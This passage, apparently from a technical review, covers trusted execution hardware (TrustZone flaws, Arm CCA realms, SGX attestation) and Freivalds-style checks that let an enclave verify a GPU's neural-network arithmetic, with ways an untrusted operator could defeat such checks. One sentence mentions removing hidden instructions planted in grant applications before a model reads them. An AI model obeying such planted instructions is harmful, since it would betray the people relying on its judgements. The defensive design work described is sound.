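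The main systematic study of TrustZone's vulnerabilities covers 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018 and focuses on systems by Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, which maintains OP-TEE. Of these reports, 187 concerned implementation errors. The largest groups were 62 cases in which trusted applications mishandled their input or output and 52 in which trusted kernels did.

The sample included 124 entries from the public CVE database of vulnerabilities, which have severity scores. The researchers also counted Linux entries for comparison:

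| System | Critical | Severe | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm's TEE | 52 | 19 | 12 | 9 | 92 |
| All other TrustZone systems | 1 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 32 |
| Linux | 242 | 254 | 393 | 758 | 1,647 |

About 43% of the TrustZone entries were critical, compared with 15% for Linux. Cerdeira and colleagues took this as a sign that TEE developers used weaker methods. The comparison is shaky because all but one of the critical entries were Qualcomm's. Cerdeira and colleagues caution that Qualcomm may have reported its bugs more diligently.

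Their inspection of the software is better evidence. None of the five systems randomised the memory layout of its kernel, a standard defence that makes bugs harder to exploit, and Trustonic's system loaded every trusted application at the same address. The Secure World was also large. On a Samsung Galaxy S7, Trustonic's monitor and operating system took up 350 KB, and the trusted applications took up about 5 MB. A checker of a few thousand lines would be a small fraction of the code whose bugs could compromise it.

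Most of that evidence is old, but newer work has found the same kinds of bugs. Manufacturers' signature checks make it hard to test trusted applications on a phone, so Mao and colleagues built an emulator that ran 67 of them, from four phone TEEs, on an ordinary computer. They found 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 applications while building the emulator and then testing 30 of the applications with automatically generated input. They reproduced 11 of the vulnerabilities on real phones, and another five were in applications that their phones didn't support.

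Several of these bugs involved how a request crosses between worlds. The caller states whether each parameter is a plain number or a memory buffer. If the trusted application doesn't check this, an attacker can send a number where the application expects a buffer, and the application will use that number as an address. Another bug was a "time of check to time of use" flaw, which also threatens SGX enclaves. The researchers concluded that even the vendors, who have the source code, had not been testing their applications this way. *Building Trust for Smart Connected Devices*, a 2021 review, had already named closed code and the lack of auditing tools among the root causes of TrustZone's problems.

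A flaw in the software that starts the chip can be as dangerous as one in a trusted application. In March 2026, the hardware-wallet maker Ledger revealed such a flaw in some phones with MediaTek processors. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* that Ledger's team connected a Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and broke its basic protections within 45 seconds, without starting Android. The team recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the secret phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets. Particle News' *Reports point to wider impact from MediaTek TEE flaw* says that Ledger blamed Trustonic's Kinibi, while Trustonic replied that the same version was secure on other companies' chips.

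Particle News identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-20435. CERT.hr's public record, *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), describes a logic error in the preloader, an early startup program, and gives it a severity score of 4.6 out of 10. The score is low partly because the attacker needs physical access to the device, which an untrusted operator already has. MediaTek (2026) said it knew of no real-world attacks. Phone makers had received the fix in January, but each still had to send it to its customers.

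One remedy is to divide up the Secure World. Since version 8.4, the ARM architecture has optionally supported a small manager at EL2 in the Secure World, which can place each trusted operating system in its own partition. A hijacked Widevine could not reach a checker in a separate partition. Manufacturers decide whether their devices have these partitions.

### Memory encryption and attestation

The filters block forbidden requests inside the chip, but they can't stop someone from reading the memory chips directly. Unlike SGX, the base design doesn't encrypt memory. Arm warns that attackers can read or change off-chip memory more easily than on-chip memory, and advises designers to choose carefully what they keep off-chip.

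A checker small enough to keep its code, keys and working data in Secure memory on the chip itself would never expose them on the external memory bus. Chips with TrustZone often have some of this memory, typically a couple of hundred kilobytes on the larger processors. Attacks on the chip itself remain possible. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack that gained low-level access to a MediaTek chip. A later section covers voltage glitching and similar methods.

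According to Cerdeira and colleagues, TrustZone hardware also lacks a mechanism for reporting software measurements securely. Manufacturers that want remote attestation, which proves to a distant customer which code is running, therefore have to build it in software. The customer must then trust the startup chain and the privileged Secure World software behind the attestation, as well as the checker.

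### Realms in the Confidential Compute Architecture

A single Secure World under the manufacturer's control doesn't suit a cloud company whose thousands of customers each have code to protect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in a different *SoK*, present Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) as a response to TrustZone's difficulties in settings such as the cloud. CCA, introduced in 2021 with version 9 of the Arm architecture, protects whole virtual machines, called realms.

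It adds two more worlds. Realms run in the Realm World, and the monitor at EL3 gets a Root World of its own. A Granule Protection Table records which world each page of memory belongs to. Only the monitor can write to the table, and it can move pages between worlds while the machine is running. Schulze and colleagues set out the access rules:

| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
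|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal World | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure World | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm World | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root World | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cloud company's hypervisor still allocates memory and decides when each realm runs, but it can't read the realm's contents. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor protects the realms.

A checker in a realm would be safe from a hijacked trusted operating system, because the Secure World can't read Realm memory. The customer would have to trust the two monitors and whatever operating system ran inside the realm. Schulze and colleagues' CCX, which runs SGX programs on ARM, reduces the trusted code to the monitor at EL3 and the enclave's own code. They tested it on an emulator and a development board because they found no publicly available hardware with CCA in May 2026.

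Even with realms, the factory camera would need the Secure World. A realm can't access anything assigned to the Secure World, so a trusted application would still have to read the pictures and operate the switch.

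## How attestation ties a result to the code that produced it

The customer can recognise a doctored SGX checker only by its measurement. Remote attestation gives the customer that measurement in a signed message that the operator can't forge. The message can also include a hash of a particular result, which ties that result to the code.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the customer sends a question to the 70-billion-parameter model and wants the SGX checker's verdict along with the answer.

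1. The customer picks a random number, called the challenge, and sends it with the question.
2. The processor has already measured the checker during loading.
3. The checker examines the GPU's work and reaches a verdict. It hashes the challenge, the question, the model's identity, the answer and the verdict into a single value, d.
4. The checker asks the processor for a report. The processor fills in the measurement, the debug flag and some version numbers, and copies d into a field reserved for the enclave's own data. It then adds an authentication code, computed with a key that the host can't obtain.
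5. A special Intel enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, verifies the code and signs the report. The signed report is the quote.
6. The company sends the answer, the verdict and the quote to the customer.

A remote customer can't verify the authentication code because doing so requires a secret key inside the machine, so the quoting enclave adds a signature that anyone can verify. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence for TDX, where the untrusted hypervisor carries the report to the quoting enclave. If the hypervisor alters the report, the authentication code no longer matches and the quoting enclave doesn't sign it.

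The customer then checks the quote. The signature must be valid, and a chain of certificates must lead from the signing key to Intel's root certificate. This shows that the quote came from a genuine Intel processor, but the operator decides when to install updates, so the processor may be running old microcode with a known leak. The customer therefore also compares the version numbers in the quote with Intel's list of current ones. The measurement must match that of the expected checker, and the debug flag must be off. Finally, the customer recomputes d and compares it with the value in the quote.

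Producing and verifying an attestation takes little time. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on Amazon's cloud servers. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5.

All the checks would also pass for a fake enclave if somebody had stolen a valid signing key, which a later section covers.

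### Binding the result

The value that the checker puts in the report is

d = H(challenge, input, model hash, output)

where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and the model hash is the hash of the weights. The customer knows the challenge and the input, has received the output, and should have learned the model hash beforehand. To pass off a different value for any of them, the operator would need two sets of values with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find.

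Each field prevents a different substitution:

| If d left out the... | The operator could... |
|---|---|
| Challenge | Reuse an old quote for the same question, from before it switched to a smaller model |
| Input | Shorten the question before the model reads it, and attach the quote to the original |
| Model hash | Have the checker pass the 8-billion-parameter model's arithmetic, and present this as a pass for the larger model |
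| Output | Get a pass for one answer and send the customer another |

The output has to include both the answer and the verdict, or the operator could present a failed check as a pass. The checker also has to make clear where each field ends. If it just joined the fields, "12" followed by "3" would give the same hash as "1" followed by "23". Hashing each field separately first avoids this, because the hashes all have the same length. Chantasantitam and colleagues' PAL\*M also includes the name of the operation, such as fine-tuning or evaluation.

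A challenge shows that a quote is recent only to the party that chose the challenge. In PAL\*M, whoever requests the computation supplies the challenge and can then pass the quote on to others. If the requester is working with the company, the others can't tell how old the quote is. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for grant applications, where an appeal board may examine a result long afterwards, and adds a timestamp from an independent authority. Jin and colleagues leave the challenge out of their hash, so an operator could reuse an old proof when a user repeats a question, which could matter if the question was about today's news.

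The input may also need more than one hash. In Bicakci's design, software removes hidden instructions from an application before the model reads it. The record contains a hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text, so an auditor can check what the cleaning removed. If the record contained only the second hash, the agency could delete an inconvenient paragraph without being detected.

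Requesting a new quote for every result can be slow relative to the prediction itself if the model is small. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) found that on SGX the hashing and the quote added between 40% and 3,955% to the time for a single prediction. The enclave can instead create a signing key when it starts, obtain one quote that covers the public half of the key, and sign each result itself. This reduced the overhead to between 17% and 117%. Every signed message then has to include the challenge, because the quote may be hours old and only shows that the key belongs to the checker.

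### What a measurement means to an outsider

An SGX measurement is 32 bytes that look random, so to learn what the code does, an outsider needs the published source code and evidence that this source produces the measurement.

Compiling the source again often gives a different hash, because build tools tend to put details such as the time and folder names into the finished file, and one different byte changes the whole hash. A reproducible build uses fixed tool versions and removes these differences, so everyone who builds the program gets an identical file. An auditor can then read the source, build it and publish the resulting measurement. A customer who can't read code can rely on that auditor, or on several auditors who don't work for the company.

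The design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes publishing the enclave's base image and build scripts so that anyone can rebuild and inspect the environment. Jin and colleagues likewise expect that users can compute the measurement from open source code. When they changed a line of the protected program as a test, the measurement failed to match in all ten trials.

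The auditor also has to read the configuration. Laminator uses Gramine, software that lets unmodified programs run in an SGX enclave, to run Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch. A Gramine configuration file lists "trusted files", whose hashes become part of the measurement, and "allowed files", which the enclave can read without an integrity check. If a developer put the list of approved model hashes in an allowed file, the operator could edit the list without changing the measurement.

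An SGX quote also identifies the key that signed the enclave's code. A customer could accept any code signed with that key and avoid looking up a new measurement after every update. But the company in the example would probably hold the key, so it could sign a checker that reports false results.

Somebody also has to maintain the list of acceptable measurements. Bicakci puts it in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and warns of a conflict of interest if the agency under scrutiny maintains the list itself. Duddu and colleagues go further and specify which claims each enclave may attest to. For example, an enclave approved for measuring accuracy can't attest to the training data.

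The weights can stay secret, since the customer only needs their hash. But if the customer got that hash from the company, the company could have hashed the wrong model. The customer has to connect the hash to other evidence, such as an independent test of the same model.

### Loaded code and executed code

Kiri and colleagues note that remote attestation shows what software is on a device, but not what the device computes afterwards. They contrast it with a proof of execution, which attests that a named function ran to completion and produced a given output. The device should issue this proof only after the function finishes, and tie it to the challenge, the code, the point where execution began, the input and the output. A later section describes their system for microcontrollers.

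If the checker's code requests a quote only after completing a check, then a quote containing d implies that a check took place. Duddu and colleagues rely on this reasoning, which works as long as the code runs as written. But SGX fixes the measurement before the program starts, so if the operator exploits a memory bug to take over the running checker, the measurement stays the same and the hijacked checker can request a quote for any d.

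Such bugs are more likely in large libraries than in a small checker. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites recent vulnerabilities in PyTorch and other machine-learning software. It also describes a risk on servers that hold several models and choose one for each request: an attacker could redirect a request to a smaller model without changing either model's code.

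Their system, EVOLVE, produces proofs of execution on Intel TDX. When a developer compiles the program, EVOLVE inserts a call to a monitor at every memory write outside the stack (where functions keep their local variables) and at every indirect call, which goes to an address the program works out as it runs. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware and knows which addresses belong to which model. It keeps four flags:

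- The requested model started.
- It finished.
- The monitor saw no forbidden write, such as another model writing to the output.
- It saw no forbidden indirect call.

The monitor puts the flags in the report with the input, the output and the challenge. The customer should reject the result unless all four flags equal 1.

With EVOLVE, requests took an average of 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that write often and compute little between writes.

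The largest model in these tests took up 29 MB and ran on an ordinary processor. EVOLVE can't yet handle a large language model on a GPU, because the monitor can't detect writes by the GPU and NVIDIA's secure drivers need an operating system kernel, which EVOLVE doesn't support. EVOLVE's rules also protect only the input, the output, the monitor and the flags, so a bug that let a model's code overwrite the model's weights would apparently leave all four flags at 1.

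A proof of execution doesn't show that the code is correct. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, proposes that researchers run their published code in a TEE to prove that it produces the reported results, but acknowledges that this wouldn't show that the code follows the method in the paper.

The company could also use the checker only for customers who ask for quotes, and give everyone else answers from the smaller model. Each quote covers only one request, so valid quotes are not evidence about requests that never reached the checker. Customers who want assurance about every answer therefore need a quote for each one.

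The hash in d also does not show that the inputs are genuine. For datasets, Laminator uses a separate certificate from an organisation that the relying party trusts.

### Attested claims about models

Researchers have used attestation to support claims about how a company trained a model, how well the model scored and which model gave an answer. The overheads below are not directly comparable, because Schnabl and colleagues compared an enclave with unprotected machines, whereas the others measured only what their own systems added to work already running in a TEE.

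| Work | Hardware | Task | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues, Laminator | Intel SGX | Training and testing small classifiers | At most 0.35% more time |
| Schnabl and colleagues, Attestable Audits | AWS Nitro Enclaves, no GPU | Three benchmarks on a compressed Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 times the price on an ordinary processor, about 48 times the price on a GPU |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues, PAL\*M | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | At most 2.3% more time |
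| Chantasantitam and colleagues, PAL\*M | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | About 3 times as long |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues, EVOLVE | Intel TDX, no GPU | Predictions from small classifiers | 1.07 to 2.13 times as long on average |

Laminator's relative overhead is small partly because training inside SGX was so slow. A text classifier with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train, and the attestation added roughly a tenth of a second. Its more useful idea is linking several attestations through the model hash. One attestation shows that a certain dataset and training program produced the model with this hash, another shows the model's accuracy on a test, and a third shows that the model gave a particular answer. A customer with all three can connect the answer to the accuracy score without seeing the weights.

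In Attestable Audits, an auditor and a model company each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the auditor's benchmark on the company's model and attests the score. Neither side sees the other's files. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 times extra cost they report is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a version using GPUs with TEEs to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times.

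The model in the enclave was compressed to 4 bits per weight and scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on the GPU. An enclave can compress the model and attest the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other but not that they behave alike. A customer served by the full model would therefore have an audit of a somewhat different one.

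A company could also repeat the audit, get a genuine attestation each time, and publish only its best score. This might gain it a few points, since the compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on three machine configurations, differences that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. As with random checks, the auditor has to limit or count the attempts. Customers also have to trust Amazon, which both operates the machines and signs the attestations.

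PAL\*M puts the model in a TDX virtual machine and includes a separate attestation from the GPU in its evidence. Attesting a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Hashing took 27 of those seconds, mostly because the weights take up 15 GB. Over a session of 50 questions, PAL\*M hashed the weights only once, and the total time rose by about 13%.

Large training datasets were harder to deal with. They often stay on an untrusted disk, and the training program reads the records in random order. An ordinary hash depends on the order, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes of the individual records instead:

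D = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q

Here h turns a record and its position into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, but including the position means the result changes if the operator supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 12. Each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which hardly matters in fine-tuning but lengthened a simple count of a dataset's properties from about 5.5 hours to 9.6.

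Chantasantitam and colleagues also used an automated prover to verify a model of PAL\*M's attestation protocol. The proof assumes that the TDX and GPU hardware works as intended, and their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, including devices attached to the memory bus.

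## Checking a neural network's matrix products from inside an enclave

A quote can prove that the genuine checker produced a result, but the checker still needs a way to tell whether the GPU's arithmetic is right. Redoing the arithmetic inside the enclave would be too slow, because an enclave runs on an ordinary processor, which is far slower than a GPU. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) showed that an enclave can check most of a neural network's arithmetic with a fraction of the computation needed to perform it. Many later systems build on this method.

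### How Slalom divides the work

A neural network alternates between linear layers and non-linear steps. A linear layer multiplies its input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights. A non-linear step then applies a function to the result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Most of a neural network's computation is in its linear layers. In VGG16, an image classifier that Tramèr and Boneh tested, the non-linear steps made up about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the GPU circuits built for matrix multiplication do over 90% of the computing in frontier AI workloads.

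Slalom gives the linear layers to the GPU and keeps everything else in the enclave:

1. The GPU multiplies the layer's input by the weights and returns the result.
2. The enclave runs a quick random check on the result and stops if the check fails.
3. The enclave applies the non-linear function itself.
4. The output becomes the input of the next layer, and the process repeats.

The enclave starts from the customer's input and computes every later input from results it has already checked, so the operator can't insert a false value between layers.

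### Freivalds' check

The random check comes from a 1977 paper by Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the GPU returns C as the product of two matrices, A and B. The checker draws a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). If C = AB, the two are equal for every s, so a correct product always passes.

Here is a small example:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]]  AB = [[4, 4], [10, 8]]

Suppose the GPU returns 9 instead of 8 as the last entry, and the checker draws s = (1, 2).

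- Bs = (2×1 + 0×2, 1×1 + 2×2) = (2, 5)
- A(Bs) = (1×2 + 2×5, 3×2 + 4×5) = (12, 26)
- Cs = (4×1 + 4×2, 10×1 + 9×2) = (12, 28)

The second numbers differ, so the checker rejects C. It would have missed the error if the second entry of s had been 0, because the false 9 would have been multiplied by zero. If the checker draws each entry of s from ten values, including 0, this happens one time in ten.

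The same reasoning works for any error. Let D = C − AB, which has at least one nonzero entry if C is wrong. Call that entry d, and suppose it is in column j. The check passes only if Ds = 0, so the row containing d has to satisfy

d × s_j + (the rest of the row times the rest of s) = 0.

Whatever the other entries of s are, only one value of s_j solves this equation. If the checker draws s_j at random from a set S of |S| values, the chance of drawing that value and accepting a wrong result is at most 1/|S|. This bound is called the soundness error. Repeating the check k times with independently drawn vectors reduces it to 1/|S|^k.

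The argument holds however many entries are wrong and however cleverly the operator chose them, as long as the operator chose C without knowing s. An operator who knew that s was (1, 2) could return (8, 9) as the last row, and the false row would pass because 8×1 + 9×2 = 26. A later section covers how s might leak.

The operator also must not be able to change C after the check, which would be a "time of check to time of use" attack. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The protected program fixes the exact bytes of A, B and the claimed C before it draws the secret vector, and afterwards it uses only the bytes of C that it checked.

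For matrices with n rows and n columns, the check takes three matrix–vector products, or 3n² multiplications. Computing AB the standard way takes n³. At n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications and the standard method takes about 69 billion, or about 1,365 times as many.

The actual saving is much smaller. When Tramèr and Boneh tested square matrices with up to 2,048 rows inside an SGX enclave, checking a product was only four to eight times faster than computing it. One likely reason is that the check uses each matrix entry only once after fetching it from memory, while a full multiplication can use it many times.

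### Turning the model into whole numbers

Models usually store their weights as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the computer rounds after every operation. If the GPU and the enclave add the same numbers in different orders, they can get slightly different totals. An exact comparison would then reject results that the GPU computed correctly.

Slalom avoids rounding during the multiplication by converting weights and inputs to whole numbers first. It multiplies each number by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds. For example, an input of 0.7 becomes 179 and a weight of −0.3 becomes −77. Their product is −13,783, which the enclave divides by 256 and rounds to −54. This represents −54/256, or about −0.211, close to the true product of −0.21.

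The check then works with these numbers modulo a prime p, so counting starts again from zero after p − 1. The modulus must be prime because the proof above divides by d, the wrong entry, and modulo a prime every nonzero number has an exact inverse. The prime must also be larger than any value in the network, or a correct result could wrap around to a wrong value.

Tramèr and Boneh chose p = 2²⁴ − 3. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so the GPU can still use its fast floating-point circuits. The enclave drew the entries of s from the range −2¹⁹ to 2¹⁹ and ran the check twice. This gave "40 bits" of soundness per layer, which means a wrong result passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 2⁴⁰. For a network with 50 layers, the operator's chance of getting any wrong answer accepted was less than 1 in 22 billion.

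Converting the models to whole numbers reduced their accuracy slightly. The share of test images classified correctly fell from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for the 50-layer version of ResNet, another image classifier. The customer gets the whole-number model's answers, so the model hash in the attestation should refer to that version.

### A shorter check for fixed weights

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so for a single customer each layer multiplies a matrix by one vector. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that the plain Freivalds check saves no computation here. To check y = xW, the checker needs Ws for a random vector s, which takes as many multiplications as xW.

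Slalom takes advantage of the fact that the weights W don't change while the model is in use. The enclave draws s once, computes Ws once and keeps both. For each new input x and claimed output y, it then only has to test whether

y·s = x·(Ws),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the earlier example, let B be the weight matrix and x = (3, 4), the second row of A. The true output is (10, 8). With s = (1, 2), the stored vector Ws is (2, 5), and both sides of the test equal 26.

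For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, this reduces the work from 67 million multiplications to 16,384, or 32,768 if the enclave tests the result twice. The enclave also no longer needs to hold the weights in memory, which cut the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, the vectors stored for testing each result twice would take roughly 50 MB, compared with about 140 GB for the weights.

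But the enclave must compute Ws from the same copy of the weights that it hashed. Otherwise, the smaller model's arithmetic could pass every later check.

Reusing s also weakens the check, because an operator that tries n wrong results against the same s raises its chance of getting one accepted by up to a factor of n. Each rejection rules out some values of s, and Merbaum and colleagues criticise Slalom because its reusable secret leaks in this way over repeated queries. The enclave could draw a new s after any failed check, but it would then have to recompute Ws from all the weights.

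The enclave doesn't need the stored secret if it checks many inputs together. Suppose the GPU has multiplied 1,000 different vectors by the same matrix. The enclave draws 1,000 random numbers, uses them to combine the inputs into one vector and the outputs into another, and then multiplies the combined input by the matrix. If every output is right, the result equals the combined output. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, this check takes about 84 million multiplications, compared with 67 billion to recompute every output. In 2018, enclaves had too little memory to make such batches practical, but this is much less of a problem on current servers.

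### Blinding the inputs

In the scheme described so far, the operator can see everything the GPU processes, including the customer's question. Slalom optionally hides the inputs by adding random numbers to them. Before the question arrives, the enclave draws a random vector r and computes rW. Later it adds r to the layer's input x and sends x + r to the GPU, which returns (x + r)W. Because the layer is linear, this equals xW + rW, so the enclave subtracts rW to get the true output.

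If W is the same small matrix, x = (3, 4) and r = (5, 1), the GPU receives x + r = (8, 5) and returns (x + r)W = (21, 10). The enclave subtracts rW = (11, 2) and gets xW = (10, 8). In the real system, the entries of r are random numbers modulo p, so x + r looks random too.

The enclave must use each r only once. If it used the same r for two inputs, the operator could subtract one blinded input from the other and learn the difference between the originals. Every layer of every request therefore needs a new r and a new rW, and computing rW takes the enclave as long as computing xW would have. Blinding saves time only if the enclave can prepare these values when it is idle. *Slalom at the Carnival* describes a later system that produces them with less computation, but Merbaum and colleagues show that one version can leak information about the input.

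Blinding hides the input from the GPU but not the weights. That is fine in the running example, because the company owns the model.

Besides its signing key, the enclave has to keep these values secret:

- **The check vector s and the stored products Ws.** The operator knows W and could use Ws to work out facts about s. Anyone who knows s can make false results pass.
- **The blinding vectors r and the products rW.** Slalom generates each r from a short secret seed and stores the products outside the enclave in encrypted form, so the enclave has to protect the seed and the encryption key. If these leak, the operator can read the inputs, but the check still works.

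Without blinding, s and Ws are the only secrets that the arithmetic check needs.

### The 2018 tests

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor, which supports SGX, and an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU. They compared it with running the whole network inside the enclave on one thread. MobileNet is a network for phones, designed to use little arithmetic, and its "fused" version leaves out some of the non-linear steps.

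| Network | Speedup with checking | Speedup with checking and blinding |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Up to 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 times | Not given |
| MobileNet, fused | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

The ResNet figures with blinding come from a preliminary version that performed all the necessary operations but didn't use properly constructed values of rW.

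MobileNet gained least because the check needs at least one multiplication for every input and output of a layer, and MobileNet's layers don't do much more than that. VGG16 does far more arithmetic per input and output, so checking saves more computation.

These speedups are relative to the enclave alone, which classified only 16 images per second with MobileNet. The unprotected GPU classified 900. Slalom's speedups correspond to roughly 60 to 100 images per second. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would hardly have helped.

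The processor reserved only 128 MB of memory for SGX, and VGG16 needs about 500 MB, so the baseline had to keep swapping encrypted pages in and out. This shortage doesn't fully explain Slalom's advantage, because when Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor without SGX, VGG16 still ran 19.5 times as fast with Slalom as with the baseline.

Slalom also moves more than 50 MB of data per image for VGG16, which is practical only because the enclave and the GPU are in the same machine. With blinding, they have to exchange data after every layer, whereas without it the GPU can run the whole network and send all its results at the end.

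The memory limit no longer applies, at least on servers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured complete Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in TEEs, including SGX and TDX. Doing without a GPU is now easier, but an ordinary processor is still slower than one.

### Training

Slalom was designed to run a trained model. Training also consists mostly of matrix products, so Freivalds' check applies in principle, but the weights change after every step, so the stored Ws is soon out of date. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on very large batches and checking each batch as a whole, but they left the problem open.

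*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) addresses private training, where blinding is also harder. The precomputed rW becomes useless when W changes, the weights may need hiding as well as the data, and the range of the numbers shifts during training, so a fixed scaling factor like 256 no longer works.

Goten uses three servers that must not collude, two of which have enclaves. The enclaves split each secret number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and give the parts to GPUs on different servers, so neither GPU can recover the number. The GPUs calculate with their parts, and the enclaves combine the results with a precomputed value from the third server to get the true product. Before each product, the enclaves choose a new scaling factor based on the largest number present.

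In a test on a small image classifier, VGG-11, Goten trained 6.84 times as fast as a system that ran entirely in SGX. Goten reached 89% accuracy within 40 hours but, unlike the slower system, didn't reach 90% in the 200 passes through the data that Ng and colleagues allowed. Some of the timings combine measurements from different machines because Google's cloud machines lacked SGX. Ng and colleagues measured the GPU and network there in a simulation mode and the enclave's work on a desktop computer.

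Goten doesn't solve the customer's problem, because it assumes that the servers follow the protocol and never checks whether the GPUs' results are right. Some other systems make the same assumption. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) describes one that needs fewer than 1,300 lines of code inside the TEE but relies on both cloud companies to follow the protocol. An untrusted operator who runs all the machines could return whatever numbers it liked.

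### Language models and attention

Systems that apply Slalom's split to language models often still hide the data from the GPU but don't check its results. *SpliTEE* (2026), for instance, assumes that the GPU may try to read the data but will compute correctly. It replaces Slalom's exact blinding with random noise because exact blinding was slower, by 2 seconds for a 400-token answer and almost 5 seconds for an 800-token one.

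Two other systems, SOTER and TSQP, use a check that takes less computation. As *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) explains, the TEE mixes a test input, whose correct output it can work out, into a batch of real ones. Each test input is a random combination of a few fixed inputs whose outputs the TEE computed in advance. This check seems weaker than Freivalds' check, which tests the real results. An operator who worked out the fixed inputs could recognise the test inputs, compute those correctly and cheat on the rest.

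The harder problem is attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query by all the earlier keys to get scores. Softmax then turns the scores into proportions by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output is an average of the values weighted by these proportions.

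Attention causes two difficulties for Slalom. Queries, keys and values all depend on the customer's text, so Slalom has no fixed matrix to prepare for. Softmax is non-linear, so the enclave would have to compute it, and the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. At 6,000 tokens, each table of scores has 36 million entries. Llama 3 8B produces 1,024 such tables, which take up about 74 GB at two bytes per number. A Slalom-style system has to bring all of this into the TEE and send a similar amount back.

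*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* found that, on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H20 GPU, a Slalom-style split between the TEE and the GPU computed attention more slowly than the TEE alone. The paper proposes VeriAttn, in which the GPU computes both the matrix products and the exponentials, and the TEE checks the results and does the final division.

Exponentials are not whole numbers, so VeriAttn needs a check that tolerates rounding. It draws the entries of the random vector w from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and accepts C if every entry of Cw − A(Bw) is smaller than a tolerance ε. The chance that a wrong C passes is at most

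2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the error in the worst row. If the error is 100 times the tolerance, it passes a single check about 0.8% of the time, and ten independent checks almost never. If the error is only as large as the tolerance, it passes one check 68% of the time and all ten about 2% of the time. Much smaller errors usually get through. In Slalom's exact check, by contrast, the size of the error makes no difference.

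As the model generates text, the TEE also stores the product of the value matrix and w and appends one number to it for each new token, so it doesn't have to recompute the whole product.

For the exponentials, VeriAttn uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Suppose the scores in one row are 0, 1 and 2, so the GPU should return 1, 2.718 and 7.389. The TEE picks secret whole numbers, say 3, 1 and 2, and raises each result to the matching power:

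1³ × 2.718¹ × 7.389² ≈ 148.4

The logarithm of 148.4 is about 5, and 3×0 + 1×1 + 2×2 is also 5. If the GPU had returned 7.5 instead of 7.389, the logarithm would have been about 5.03. Because the powers are secret, the operator can't make one entry too large and another too small so that the errors cancel. The TEE doesn't need the individual scores, because it can combine the keys using the same secret numbers and multiply the query by the result. Each row then takes one logarithm instead of thousands of exponentials.

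In tests on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, checking was much faster than recomputing:

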